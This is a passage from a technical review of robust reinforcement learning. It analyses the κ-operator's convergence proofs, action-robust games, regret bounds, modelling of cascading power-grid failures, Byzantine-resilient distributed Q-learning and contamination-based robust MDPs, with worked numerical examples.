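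The update target of Q(κ) is lower than that of Q-learning by γκ times the gap between the estimated values of the best and worst actions in the next state. Q-learning's own target brings the estimates closer to the ordinary values by a factor of γ, and by an older lemma from the study of Q-learning and SARSA, the estimates still converge to those values if the error added at each step goes to zero. Here the error is the difference between the two targets, which goes to zero if κ does and the gap stays bounded. Klima and colleagues do not spell out that the gap stays bounded, but this follows from bounded rewards. If no reward exceeds r in size and γ is below one, estimates that start within r / (1 − γ) of zero never leave that range.

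This theorem shows that temporary caution does no lasting harm to ordinary performance, but it does not guarantee safety. In the cliff task, a learner that lets κ fade returns to the path along the edge. Anyone who wants protection after training has to keep κ fixed and rely on the other result.

A third theorem proves that the version for two cooperating agents, which share one table for their joint actions, also converges for fixed κ. The value of an attack on one agent is computed with two nested operations, for example by taking the maximum over the partner's actions and then the minimum over the hijacked agent's. Each operation is a non-expansion, meaning that it cannot increase distances, so their combination is also a non-expansion and the earlier convergence proof still applies. The agents must be able to communicate freely during learning to build the shared table.

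### Weak points in the proofs

The paper justifies the weighted average with the claim that any linear combination of non-expansions is a non-expansion. This is too broad, because doubling the maximum doubles every difference, and the maximum minus the minimum can change by 2d if the best action's value rises by d and the worst action's falls by d. The claim is true when the weights are non-negative and add up to at most one. Since κ is a probability, the weights κ and 1 − κ meet both conditions, and the theorems for a single learner still hold.

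The distinction matters to a designer who adjusts κ freely to control caution. One can write the value of a state as the maximum minus λ times the gap between the maximum and the minimum, and this formula allows λ to exceed one. The weight on the maximum is then negative, and a change of d in the table can change the value by as much as (2λ − 1)d. With γ = 0.9, the contraction argument fails once λ reaches about 1.06.

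The weights must also stay fixed when the Q-values change. A random fault or a stuck breaker meets this condition because its behaviour does not depend on the Q-values. Takeover probabilities that vary from state to state also meet it, so the argument covers much of the general κ-operator, even though the theorems are stated only for one attacker with one κ. The argument can fail for an attacker who favours bad actions more strongly the worse they look, because changing the Q-values then also changes the weights.

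The two-agent version of Expected SARSA(κ) has the same difficulty. Its formula averages values over the partner's policy, which depends on the table, and then takes the minimum over the hijacked agent's actions. Suppose the partner never explores and can go left or right. When the other agent acts properly, left is worth −10 and right −10.1. Under attack, left is worth −100 and right −20. The partner prefers left, so the value under attack is −100. If the estimate of −10 drops to −10.2, the partner prefers right and the value under attack becomes −20. A change of 0.2 in one entry therefore moves the result by 80, whereas a non-expansion could move it by at most 0.2. Two-agent Q(κ) avoids this problem because its formula lets the partner respond to the attacker's move, so it gives −20 in both cases. The published proof does not establish that two-agent Expected SARSA(κ) must converge, although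 it may well do so in practice.

The operator is a contraction only because γ is below one, yet Klima and colleagues used γ = 1 in all their experiments, so the theorems do not cover them. Without discounting, the operator is only a non-expansion, and the equation may have many solutions. For example, if the only option in a state is to wait for no reward, any number is a consistent value for that state. This is less of a problem in the cliff task, because every move has a negative reward and reaching the goal ends the task. On the edge route with κ = 0.1, the learner has a 25% chance of making all 13 moves undisturbed, so no attacker can keep it from the goal forever. The theory of stochastic shortest-path problems, which are undiscounted tasks with a final goal, probably covers such cases, but the paper does not use it.

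Several experiments also used a constant learning rate of 0.1, which violates the condition that the squared learning rates have a finite sum. This is harmless in a grid without randomness, because the condition is needed only to remove sampling noise, and the targets of Q(κ) and Expected SARSA(κ) have none there.

Klima and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that Expected SARSA(κ) converges when κ stays fixed and exploration fades. Most designers would want this combination, since the learner ends up guarding against attackers and no longer taking exploratory actions. The lemma they use for a vanishing κ seems to be enough to prove the conjecture. At fixed κ, the targets of Expected SARSA(κ) and Q(κ) differ only through exploratory actions, by at most γ(1 − κ)ε times the gap between the best and worst action values. This difference goes to zero with ε, which leaves a contraction towards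 the robust Q-function plus a vanishing error.

Even with these repairs, the robust Q-function is optimal only for average cost, given the attacker and attack rate that the designer assumed. Suppose a shortcut saves 2 units of cost but passes one point where a hostile action would cost 1,000. With κ = 0.001, the expected loss there is 1, so the optimal policy takes the shortcut, and a perfectly converged table would recommend it. The chance of disaster is one in a thousand per trip and 63% over a thousand trips. A designer who wants to cap the probability of disaster has to impose that limit separately.

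### The same equation as a game

The κ-operator assumes that the attacker picks the action with the lowest Q-value. A more demanding approach is to let the attacker use any strategy and determine what return the learner can still guarantee. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) take this approach in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*. In their "probabilistic action robust" problem, the learner has a policy π, an adversary has a policy π̄, and the system executes the mixture (1 − κ)π + κπ̄. The value of π is its expected return against the adversary who harms it most, and the best policy is the one with the highest value.

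This leads to the robust equation already given. For fixed Q-values, the mixture gives a state the value:

(1 − κ) Σₐ π(s, a) Q(s, a) + κ Σₐ π̄(s, a) Q(s, a)

The learner's probabilities appear only in the first sum and the adversary's only in the second. The learner therefore does best by putting all its probability on the action with the highest Q-value, whatever the adversary does, and the adversary puts all its probability on the action with the lowest. The result is (1 − κ) max Q + κ min Q, the value that Q(κ) uses. Since the contraction argument shows that the solution is unique, the two problems have the same optimal values.

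Tessler and colleagues prove that the learner can guarantee the same value whether it announces its policy before or after the adversary does, a property known as duality. They also prove that some optimal policy is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state. Unlike in Littman's minimax-Q, only one player acts at any step, so being predictable does not reduce the value the learner can guarantee.

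The same paper studies a second problem, in which the adversary blends an action ā into the learner's action a, so that the system executes (1 − κ)a + κā. Here κ is the adversary's share of the action rather than a probability. This might represent a constant force on a robot, whereas the probabilistic version represents a sudden push. Tessler and colleagues show that deterministic policies can be strictly worse than stochastic ones in the blended problem. For example, suppose each action is a number between −1 and 1, κ is 0.5, and the reward is the absolute value of the blended action. Any fixed choice a earns nothing, because the adversary can answer with −a. A learner that picks 1 or −1 with equal probability earns 0.5 on average, whatever the adversary does.

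The game formulation of Q(κ) gives a guarantee that the convergence theorems do not. The robust value is a lower bound on the policy's expected return against every attacker that takes control with probability κ at each step, including random faults, because the game assumes the worst such attacker. The bound also covers attacks at a lower rate, since an attacker can always take the action the learner would have taken. Remembering the past or planning ahead does not help the attacker, because once the learner's policy is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process, which always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. The guarantee does not cover attackers who can choose when they have control, such as an intruder who waits for the most exposed state or keeps control for ten steps.

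Tessler and colleagues also treat their problem as a case of robust Markov decision processes, in which a policy is evaluated under the worst model in an uncertainty set. Here the set contains one model for each possible adversary. Most robust methods need someone to decide which errors in the transition probabilities are plausible, but here κ and the learner's available actions determine them.

When the model is known, Tessler and colleagues compute the solution by alternating two steps. The learner finds its best policy against the current adversary, and then the adversary switches, in each state, to the action that looks worst for the learner under the resulting values. Each round multiplies the distance between the values and the solution by at most γ. In a softer version, the adversary moves only a fraction η of the way to its new policy, and the bound becomes 1 − η + γη. With γ = 0.9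 and η = 0.1, this bound is 0.99, so the guaranteed convergence is roughly ten times slower. Tessler and colleagues expect the soft version to cope better with errors in the values, but left the analysis of such errors to later work.

### How much experience the robust optimum takes

All of these results concern the limit of endless learning or planning with a known model, and they do not establish how good the policy is after a given amount of training. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) does so for tasks with episodes of exactly H steps. The Q-values then depend on how many steps remain, and one can compute them backwards from the end, where future value is zero. At each step the value of a state is again (1 − κ) max Q + κ min Q. The calculation stops after H steps, so it needs no discounting,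 which removes the problem with γ = 1 for tasks of fixed length.

In this setting, Liu and colleagues give their own proof of duality and of the existence of a deterministic optimal policy. Their main contribution is an algorithm that keeps two tables, an optimistic one that stays above the best achievable robust values and a pessimistic one that stays below the robust values of the current policy. A bonus for rarely tried actions widens the gap between the tables and shrinks as data come in. The learner acts on the optimistic table, so it tries any action that might still be best. With probability κ at each step, the algorithm instead simulates an attack by taking the worst action in the pessimistic table.

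With high probability, the true values stay in this order throughout training:

optimistic estimate ≥ best robust value ≥ robust value of the current policy ≥ pessimistic estimate

The two outer numbers serve as a certificate. Suppose an episode has 100 steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each, and the estimates for the starting state are 82 and 75. Then the current policy earns at least 75 on average under the assumed attacks, and no policy could do better by more than 7. Q(κ) produces only a single estimate and doesn't show how far off it may be, so the certificate is much more useful to someone deciding whether to deploy a policy. Like that estimate, though, it applies only to the average over many episodes and to the assumed κ.

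Liu and colleagues measure the speed of learning by regret, which is the total shortfall of the policies used during training. For each episode, one takes the best robust value minus the robust value of that episode's policy, and adds these up. After K episodes, the regret is at most of the order:

√(SAH³K) · ι + S²AH³ι²

S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps per episode and K the number of episodes. The factor ι is the logarithm of 2SAHK/δ, where δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. The main term grows with the square root of K, so the average shortfall per episode halves when the number of episodes quadruples.

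No algorithm can improve on the main term by more than logarithmic factors, because with κ = 0 the problem is an ordinary one, for which an earlier result shows that regret of order √(SAH³K) is unavoidable in the worst case. Robustness against lost control therefore requires almost no extra data, at least in order of magnitude. General methods for two-player games could also solve the problem, but their guarantees require more episodes, by a factor of A for one method and H² for another. Liu and colleagues also analyse a version that does not build a model of the environment. In their experiments, the main algorithm learned faster than the method of Klima and colleagues.

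However, the square-root term dominates only once the number of episodes K exceeds S³AH³ι. The cliff grid has 38 cells outside the cliff and four actions, and any sensible route takes at most 20 steps, so the threshold is about 1.8 billion episodes even without ι. Real learners solve this grid in a tiny fraction of that, so the bound describes how difficulty grows with the size of the task rather than how long training will take. It also shows why tables are impractical for a power grid, because S appears in every term and a thousand lines that can each be open or closed have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations.

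### Guarantees without a table

For large problems, a learner replaces the table with a function that has far fewer adjustable numbers, such as a neural network. This is called function approximation, and it lets the learner generalise from states it has seen to similar ones. Each update then has a second step, in which the learner fits its function as closely as it can to the new target values from the operator. The operator is still a contraction, but the fitting step may increase the largest error by more than the operator reduced it.

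Q(κ) can diverge with function approximation even when the function can represent the true values exactly. An example needs only two states and one adjustable number w. The function gives the first state the value w and the second the value 2w. Both states lead to the second state with no reward, so both true values are zero and w = 0 represents them exactly. If w starts at 1, both targets are γ times the second state's value, which is 2γ. No w matches both targets, and the least-squares fit, with equal weight on both states, is w = 6γ/5. With γ = 0.9, each round of updating and fitting multiplies w by 1.08, so w reaches about 2,200 after 100 rounds. The example has only one action, so the maximum equals the minimum, κ makes no difference, and Q(κ) diverges just as ordinary Q-learning does.

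The trouble comes partly from the equal weights. The system spends almost all its time in the second state, and a fit weighted to reflect this would converge. But a robust learner can't easily use such weights, because its data come from normal operation, while the values it must estimate depend on what happens under attack or failure, when the system visits other states. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) describes a second obstacle, which applies to robust operators in general. A family of functions that can represent the ordinary values may be unable to represent the robust ones, because applying the operator to one member of the family can give a function outside it. Earlier theory avoided this by assuming that γ is small or that the transition probabilities have a linear structure. A small γ does help in the two-state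 example, where w shrinks whenever γ is below 5/6.

Ghosh and colleagues instead assume that the family is complete, meaning that applying the robust operator to any function in the family gives a function that is also in it. Their algorithm keeps every function in the family that fits the data about as well as the best one, and acts on whichever of these predicts the highest return. They prove that the regret after K episodes of H steps is at most of the order √(dH²B²K), up to logarithmic factors, plus a term for the error in approximating the worst case. B bounds the quantities used in computing the worst case. The number d, called the robust Bellman–Eluder dimension, is roughly how many different situations the learner has to experience before further ones reveal no new kind of error in its values.

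Neither S nor A appears in this bound, which is the main advance over results for tables. However, the bound can still depend on the size of the problem through d and the size of the function family. For a full table, Ghosh and colleagues calculate that the required number of samples grows with S²A². The gain therefore depends on how much of the problem's structure the chosen functions capture. Completeness is also hard to verify for a neural network, and for a real grid it would have to be assumed.

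The theorem also differs in the danger it covers. In the uncertainty set of Ghosh and colleagues, transition probabilities deviate somewhat from the nominal ones, but the agent keeps control of its actions. They also assume that the worst case never includes a transition that is impossible in the nominal environment. Without such an assumption, the amount of experience needed can grow exponentially. In a cliff grid without randomness, each move has only one possible outcome, so the uncertainty set contains only the nominal environment, and the robust policy would walk along the edge. The κ-operator accounts for the danger of falling because it includes the other actions available in the cell, not just other outcomes of the intended one.

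The κ-operator ought to be the easier case in one respect, because it needs only the largest and smallest Q-values in the next state, whereas finding the worst transition probabilities means solving an optimisation problem for every state and action. A similar theorem for Q(κ) may therefore be provable, but none of the proofs by Klima, Tessler, Liu and their colleagues establishes one. When a neural network replaces the table of Q-values, the evidence for the κ-operator is experimental.

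## Representing failures that spread

In a network, the harm from one failure depends on what the other components do next and whether they fail too. In most examples so far, a single learner controlled either everything or nothing. The two-agent version of Q(κ), in which each agent controls part of one system, shows how the κ-operator handles several components, but it leaves out the case that matters most in a cascade.

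### Two agents, one attack at a time

The two agents have separate sets of actions and receive the same reward. They share one table, Q(s, a₁, a₂), which holds a value for every pair of actions. With probability κ an attacker takes over one of the agents, and each is equally likely to be the victim. Klima and colleagues give this formula for two-agent Q(κ) in their 2019 paper:

V(s) = (1 − κ) maxₐ₁ maxₐ₂ Q(s, a₁, a₂) + (κ/2) minₐ₁ maxₐ₂ Q(s, a₁, a₂) + (κ/2) minₐ₂ maxₐ₁ Q(s, a₁, a₂)

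The first term is the value without an attack, when both agents pick the best pair of actions. In the second, the attacker picks agent 1's action and agent 2 picks the best response to it. The third term swaps the two agents' roles.

As an illustration, suppose two substation controllers, A and B, can each run normally, hold some capacity in reserve, or do something harmful. In some state the pairs have these values:

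| | B normal | B reserve | B harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| A normal | −10 | −12 | −100 |
| A reserve | −12 | −14 | −30 |
| A harmful | −100 | −30 | −1,000 |

Without an attack, the state is worth −10. If an attacker controls A, A takes the harmful action, B responds by using its reserve, and the result is −30. With κ = 0.1, the value is 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−30) = −12.

This assumes that B notices the attack and responds within the same step. The paper describes the attacker as all-knowing and moving last, but putting the minimum outside the maximum lets the healthy partner move last. The two 2018 workshop papers used a different formula, in which the partner keeps to the action it had planned for normal operation, so an attack yields −100 and the state has a value of −19.

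Neither formula lets the agents prepare. If they have to commit to their actions before they know whether an attack is coming, the value should be:

V(s) = maxₐ₁,ₐ₂ [(1 − κ) Q(s, a₁, a₂) + (κ/2) min_b Q(s, b, a₂) + (κ/2) min_b Q(s, a₁, b)]

This formula is not in any of the three papers, but it follows from their assumptions about the attacker. In the example, the best choice is for both controllers to hold reserves, which gives 0.9 × (−14) + 0.1 × (−30) = −15.6, compared with −19 for running normally. Agents that pick the pair of actions with the highest Q-value would run normally. With several agents, it therefore isn't enough to include the risk of attack in the value of the next state, because the healthy agent's current action also determines how much harm an attack on its partner does.

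The committed version is still a contraction when γ is below one, because it only combines weighted averages, minima and maxima. The 2018 formula is not a contraction, because the partner's planned action can switch abruptly, as in two-agent Expected SARSA(κ).

### When one failure causes another

The first workshop paper assigns weights to four cases for two agents: 1 − κ to no attack, κ/2 to an attack on only the first, κ/2 to an attack on only the second, and 0 to an attack on both. Ignoring the last case is reasonable if failures are rare and independent. For example, if two such components each fail with probability 0.01, both fail with probability 0.0001.

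When one failure can cause another, failures are no longer independent. Suppose two components each fail independently at first with probability 0.01, and when exactly one fails, it brings down the other with probability 0.3. Exactly one fails at first with probability 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198, so both end up failed with probability 0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.0198 = 0.00604. This is about 60 times the probability without spreading, although each component is no more likely to fail on its own.

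In the substation example, a state with a single failure has a value of −30 (if the partner responds in time, as in the 2019 formula), and a state with a double failure has a value of −1,000.

| Assumption | Neither fails | Exactly one fails | Both fail | V(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, κ = 0.0199 | 0.9801 | 0.0199 | 0 | −10.40 |
| Independent failures | 0.9801 | 0.0198 | 0.0001 | −10.50 |
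| Failures that spread | 0.9801 | 0.01386 | 0.00604 | −16.26 |

Leaving out double failures causes an error of 0.1 when failures are independent and almost 6 when they spread. Raising κ to about 0.31 would bring the one-at-a-time formula to −16.26, but it would make the learner just as cautious in a state where a double failure is no worse than a single one and the correct value is still about −10.4.

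Experiments with larger teams point to the same gap. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that policies trained against attacks on one agent at a time remain vulnerable to coordinated attacks, such as attacking one agent and then the teammates that come to help it.

### Joint failures and rising load

Klima and colleagues anticipated this objection. They write in the 2019 paper that dropping the one-at-a-time assumption is straightforward and that they kept it for clarity. The general form of the operator does allow joint failures and probabilities that depend on the state. But the papers do not cover what this means for cascades, so the formulas and numbers from here to the end of the discussion of lasting failures are an extension of their model.

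The first change is to give joint failures a weight. For every set F of components that might fail together, let W_F(s) be the value of the state when an attacker chooses the actions of the components in F and the healthy ones respond as well as they can. If w(F | s) is the probability that exactly this set fails, then:

V(s) = Σ_F w(F | s) W_F(s)

With two components, this sum has four terms, and the last row of the table above is an example. Because each W_F is a minimum over some actions and a maximum over the others, and the weights are non-negative and add up to one, the operator is still a contraction when γ is below one. For random faults, an average can replace the minimum, and the same argument applies.

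The second change makes the weights depend on load. A heavily loaded line has less room for the power that a failed neighbour sheds onto it. Suppose the chance that one failure causes the other is 0.3 at high load and 0.05 at low load. Lowering the load then reduces the probability of a double failure from 0.00604 to 0.00109 and raises the value of the state from −16.26 to −11.46. Without discounting, the learner would give up as much as 4.8 units of reward to reach the state with the lower load, even though each component is equally likely to fail first in both states.

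The contraction argument also holds after this change, since it only requires that the weights do not depend on the Q-values. Load meets this condition if it is part of the state.

### Failures that last

The κ-operator draws a new controller at every step, but a failed transformer is usually still out of service at the next one. Klima and colleagues considered adding a marker to the state that records who has control, which would let the model represent failures that persist. If the learner knows how control shifts, it can learn about attacks without experiencing them.

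Take one learner and one attacker. The attacker gains control with probability κ per step, and the learner regains it with probability ρ. One table, Q_in, holds the values of actions while the learner has control, and a second, Q_out, holds them while the attacker does. After each observed step, the two update targets are:

- for Q_in: r + γ [(1 − κ) maxₐ Q_in(s′, a) + κ minₐ Q_out(s′, a)]
- for Q_out: r + γ [ρ maxₐ Q_in(s′, a) + (1 − ρ) minₐ Q_out(s′, a)]

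An action has the same physical effect whoever chose it, so the learner can update both tables from one ordinary step and never has to lose control in training. The weights in each target add up to one, so the largest difference across the two tables still shrinks by a factor of γ. If ρ = 1 − κ, control at the next step no longer depends on who has it now, so the two targets are equal and the method reduces to Q(κ).

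Persistence matters when an attacker needs several steps to do damage. With κ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, the attacker has control about 9% of the time, and 66% of takeovers last five steps or more. If control were drawn independently at each step with κ = 0.09, the attacker would have control about as often, but only about 0.007% of takeovers would last that long, so the ordinary Q(κ) would give a state five hostile steps from disaster almost the same value as a safe one.

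With several components, the state must record which ones have already failed. A cascade is then a sequence of ordinary transitions. For example, one component fails with probability 0.01, and while it is out, the other fails with probability 0.3 per step. The learner can act in between, such as by taking load off the second component. A tripped line, unlike a hijacked controller, changes the physics of the system, so the learner must practise in damaged states, presumably in a simulator, to find out how the damaged system behaves.

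Whether to represent a cascade with a weight on the joint failure or a record of lost components depends on the length of a time step. In the Iberian blackout, 24 seconds passed between the first trip near Granada and the loss of the lines to France and Morocco. For a controller that acts every five minutes, all of this would have happened within a single step. It would have needed a weight on the joint failure, because a record of lost components would have given it no chance to intervene.

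### The number of failure patterns

The computation required grows quickly with the number of simultaneous failures considered. A system with 100 components has 101 patterns with at most one failure, 5,051 with at most two and 166,751 with at most three. Each pattern needs a probability and a search over the actions of the failed and healthy components. If failures persist, the state space must also include a copy of every state for each pattern. Because the largest failures do the most harm, it would be better to rank patterns by probability times damage than to cut the list off at two failures.

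Outage records suggest that the list can be much shorter in practice. Zhou, Dobson and colleagues (2019), in *A Markovian influence graph formed from utility line outage data*, used 14 years of records from a large North American utility with 614 lines. They grouped 9,741 outages into 6,687 cascades, and divided each cascade into generations of lines that went out within the same minute or so. Of the 2⁶¹⁴ possible sets of lines, only 1,094 occurred, fewer than twice the number of lines, and half of them contained several lines. Limiting the model to at most two failed lines per set would allow 188,806 patterns and still exclude every larger set that occurred.

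Zhou and colleagues estimated the probability that one set of outages follows another by counting how often this happened in the data. Many sets appeared only a few times, so they adjusted the estimated chance that a cascade stops after a given set towards the average for all sets. With their formula, if a set started a cascade once and nothing followed, the estimated chance of stopping is 91% instead of 100%. In their model, the probability that a cascade reaches ten or more generations is 0.0022, and they found by resampling the data that this figure is accurate to within a factor of about 1.44.

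This is encouraging for choosing weights for joint failures, but the estimates don't transfer directly. They are averages over 14 years of operating conditions, so they don't show how risk depends on the current load. In the data, cascades also became more likely to continue the longer they had lasted, which a record of only the latest outages would miss. And an attacker may well choose a combination of lines that has never failed by accident. One alternative is to train an adversary to find damaging combinations. *Fault Tolerant Multi-Agent Learning with Adversarial Budget Constraints* (2025) does this by adding an agent that learns when to cause a malfunction and in which agent.

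### Learners that cannot communicate

For agents that cannot build a shared table, Klima and colleagues proposed a version in their second workshop paper in which each agent assumes that its partner will take the action it has taken most often so far. If â₂ is this action for the partner of agent 1, then agent 1 uses:

V(s) = (1 − κ/2) maxₐ₁ Q(s, a₁, â₂) + (κ/2) minₐ₁ Q(s, a₁, â₂)

Agent 1 cannot see its partner's table, so it cannot predict what an attacker would make the partner do. The formula therefore treats the κ/2 chance of an attack on the partner as normal operation. In the substation example with κ = 0.1, controller A expects B to run normally and values the state at 0.95 × (−10) + 0.05 × (−100) = −14.5, while the shared-table formula from the same paper gives −19. Each agent counts half of the risk from single attacks, and neither counts a joint failure.

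Even so, the two agents together guard against more than ordinary Q-learners do, because each avoids states where its own hijacking would be disastrous. In a small grid world, Q(κ) without communication earned clearly more under attack than Q-learning. But with the assumed κ fixed at 0.01, both κ-methods did about as well as plain Expected SARSA. The 2019 convergence theorem relies on the shared table, so it does not apply to the version without communication. Each agent also faces a partner whose behaviour keeps changing as it learns.

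### A hostile node in a network of learners

When agents do communicate, an attacker can corrupt what they learn without changing their actions. A compromised node could report that a disastrous action is harmless, and the minimum in the κ-operator would then not reflect the danger. Research on this problem builds on QD-learning, a distributed form of Q-learning in which each agent knows only its own costs and the agents try to find the policy with the lowest average cost. At each step, an agent makes an ordinary Q-learning update with its own cost and also moves its estimate towards those of its neighbours.

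*Towards Resilience for Multi-Agent QD-Learning* (Xie, Mou and Sundaram, 2021) shows that one hostile agent can defeat QD-learning by never changing its value estimate. The honest agents keep moving towards their neighbours' estimates while the influence of their own costs fades, so they all converge to the hostile agent's estimate.

A subtler attack works against any algorithm that finds the optimum when all nodes are honest. The hostile node follows the rules but lies about its costs. Suppose the honest agents' costs add up to 6 for action X and 22 for action Y, while the hostile node's true costs are 5 and 1. If it claims costs of −1 and −21, the totals become 5 and 1, and the network learns to choose Y instead of X. No one can detect the lie, because an honest node could really have those costs. No algorithm can therefore both find the exact optimum when all nodes are honest and protect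 against a node that lies, so Xie and colleagues settle for an approximate solution.

In their resilient version, each agent discards the F highest of the neighbours' values that exceed its own and the F lowest of those below its own. With F = 1, an agent at 20 whose neighbours report 18, 21, 23 and 10,000 keeps only 21 and 23. The guarantee has two conditions:

- No honest agent has more than F hostile neighbours.
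- The network is (2F + 1)-robust. This means that, for any two separate groups of nodes, at least one group contains a node with 2F + 1 or more neighbours outside its group.

The honest agents' estimates then end up within R of the best values for the honest agents as a whole. R is the largest difference between the Q-values that any two of them would learn from their own costs alone. The agents are sure to find the best policy only if the values of different actions are at least 2R apart. If γ = 0.9 and the agents' expected costs differ by up to 1, R can be as large as 10, which requires a gap of 20. R is zero when all agents have the same costs, but in that case they have little need to pool their information.

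In *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, Lee and Panagou (2026) recover the exact optimum by assuming a weaker attacker, who can alter messages on up to F links in each communication round while every agent stays honest. Agents pass on their neighbours' values as well as their own, and an agent accepts a value only if it receives at least 3F + 1 identical copies. The attacker can produce at most 3F false copies, because altered messages can mislead up to 2F agents in the first round, two per link, and F more copies can be false in the second.

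For this to work, any two agents must share either at least 6F + 1 neighbours or none (counting each agent as its own neighbour), and the pairs that share enough must connect the whole network. Checking this condition takes time proportional to the cube of the number of agents. But checking the robustness condition of Xie and colleagues is co-NP-complete, so no efficient method is known for large networks.

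Lee and Panagou simulated ten agents that had to assign pairs of robots to six tasks, with one corrupted link per round. Their method found the best pair for every task, while the earlier trimming method chose the wrong pair for four of the six. But this network had 42 of the 45 possible links. Withstanding two corrupted links would take at least 14 agents, also very densely connected, and few infrastructure networks come close to that density.

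Both methods protect the exchange of information and assume that a central controller's actions are carried out as intended, or are at least visible to everyone. The κ-operator covers the opposite case, where the values are trustworthy but the actions may not be. A designer could use the κ-average in each agent's own update and still filter messages. The local update would still be a contraction, but the published convergence proofs do not cover the combination.

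## Other operators that mark down risky states

The κ-operator treats only the choice of who acts next as uncertain, whereas a robust Markov decision process allows for errors in the transition probabilities. A risk measure takes those probabilities as given but gives more weight to bad outcomes. A safety value ignores the amount of reward and records only whether the learner can still avoid failure, and a new operator from October 2026 combines such a value with the ordinary one. These methods respond very differently to a danger that exists in one state but not in the next.

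### The worst transition model in a set

A robust Markov decision process has an uncertainty set 𝒫(s, a) for each state and action, containing every distribution over next states that the designer considers possible. The update uses the worst of them:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ min_{p ∈ 𝒫(s, a)} Σₛ′ p(s′) V(s′), where V(s′) = maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

Here r(s, a) denotes the reward, because R has another meaning in this literature. Suppose an action leads to a state worth −10 with a probability between 0.95 and 0.99, and otherwise to one worth −100. The minimum expected value of the next state is −14.5, which occurs when the probability is 0.95. On average, the resulting policy earns at least its robust value in every model in the set.

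Researchers describe the minimum as the move of an opponent called nature. In the formula, nature chooses separately for each state and action, a property called (s, a)-rectangularity. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lₚ Uncertainty Sets* (2026) describes this as nature seeing the learner's action before choosing the transition. The property lets the learner update each table entry separately, and the operator is a contraction when γ is below one. According to Petrik's lecture slides *Safe RL* (2023), without any such structure the problem is NP-hard and has no value function to update.

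Rectangularity also adds pessimism. In the cliff world, a steady wind of unknown direction would blow the same way in every cell, but a rectangular opponent can make it blow south along the edge and west everywhere else. The learner then prepares for a wind pattern that cannot occur.

Under a weaker assumption, s-rectangularity, nature chooses for each state before the action is known. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) notes that the best policy may then be random. Suppose one of two parallel lines is faulty and a controller must send power down one of them. Always picking the same line may fail every time, while a coin toss succeeds half the time. Under (s, a)-rectangularity the coin toss doesn't help, because nature can make either line fail once the controller has picked it.

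The inner minimum takes time to compute, but deciding which models belong in the set is harder. Petrik reports that an ordinary update took 0.04 seconds in an inventory problem with 200 states and actions. A general-purpose solver needed 1.1 minutes for the (s, a)-rectangular version and 16.7 minutes for the s-rectangular one, but specialised algorithms cut both to under a second.

### Contamination from anywhere

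The contamination set is a popular choice because it needs no solver. With probability 1 − R the environment behaves as observed, and with probability R nature moves the system to any state it likes. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2021) took the idea from Huber's work of 1965 on robust detection. The update target is:

r + γ [(1 − R) V(s′) + R minₓ V(x)]

The minimum runs over all states x. This looks like Q(κ) with a minimum over states in place of actions, but it behaves very differently:

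1. Let m be the lowest state value in the solution. It is one number, the same for every state and action.
2. The solution therefore satisfies Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γRm + γ(1 − R) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).
3. This is the ordinary Bellman equation for a problem with discount factor γ′ = γ(1 − R) and a constant c = γRm added to every reward.
4. The constant changes every Q-value by c(1 + γ′ + γ′² + …) = c / (1 − γ′). All actions move together, so their ranking stays the same.

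The robust policy is therefore the ordinary optimal policy of the nominal environment with a smaller discount factor, γ(1 − R). *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (2022) states this as a proposition, and *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) likewise notes that the penalty term does not depend on the policy. If reaching a goal ends the task, the constant stops applying there and also acts as a fixed penalty per step, but this penalty is still the same in every state.

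A lower discount factor can make a policy less cautious. With γ = 0.99, setting R = 0.1 lowers the factor to 0.891, so a disaster 20 steps ahead counts for 10% of its full penalty instead of 82%. Raising R for safety therefore reduces the weight on distant dangers.

*Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) derives the same smaller discount factor for tasks whose worst state is a failure worth zero, and treats this as evidence that a shorter horizon gives more robustness. That inference is reasonable if an error could move the system to any state at any moment, because long plans would be worth little. In a network, though, most failures develop from the system's current state, and some states are much closer to disaster than others.

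The states N and W show the problem. Suppose the two actions in N lead with certainty to states worth −10 and −100, and those in W to states worth −12 and −15. The moves themselves bring no reward, there is no discounting, and no state is worth less than −100. Under contamination from anywhere:

V(N) = −10(1 − R) − 100R

V(W) = −12(1 − R) − 100R

For any R below one, N's value exceeds W's by 2(1 − R), so the learner never switches to W. W receives the full penalty for a state that no action there can reach.

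A related set, the total-variation ball, lets nature move up to a share R of the probability from any next states to any others. The 2021 paper shows that this ball contains the contamination set, which makes the ball at least as pessimistic, although a remark in the paper claims the opposite. When transitions are deterministic, the two sets give the same values, because the worst nature can do is move a share R to the worst state. The total-variation ball therefore never switches to W either.

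### Contamination from neighbouring states

Hwang and Hong (2023), in *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning*, keep the contamination set but remove the implausible jumps. They give the example of a drone, which a gust can push to a nearby position but not to the other end of the map. They define the neighbours of a state s, written 𝒩(s), as all states that the nominal environment can reach from s in one step under some action. The target for an action taken in s becomes:

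r + γ [(1 − R) V(s′) + R min_{x ∈ 𝒩(s)} V(x)]

The last term uses the neighbours of s, so it is the same for every action in s and does not directly change which action is best. Like the κ-operator, the term works by lowering the value of s itself. For N and W, the formula gives the same values as the κ-operator with R in place of κ, so the learner switches to W at the same point, R = 2/87.

If transitions are deterministic and all actions in a state give the same immediate reward, the worst action is the one that leads to the worst neighbour, so both operators produce the same state values when R = κ.

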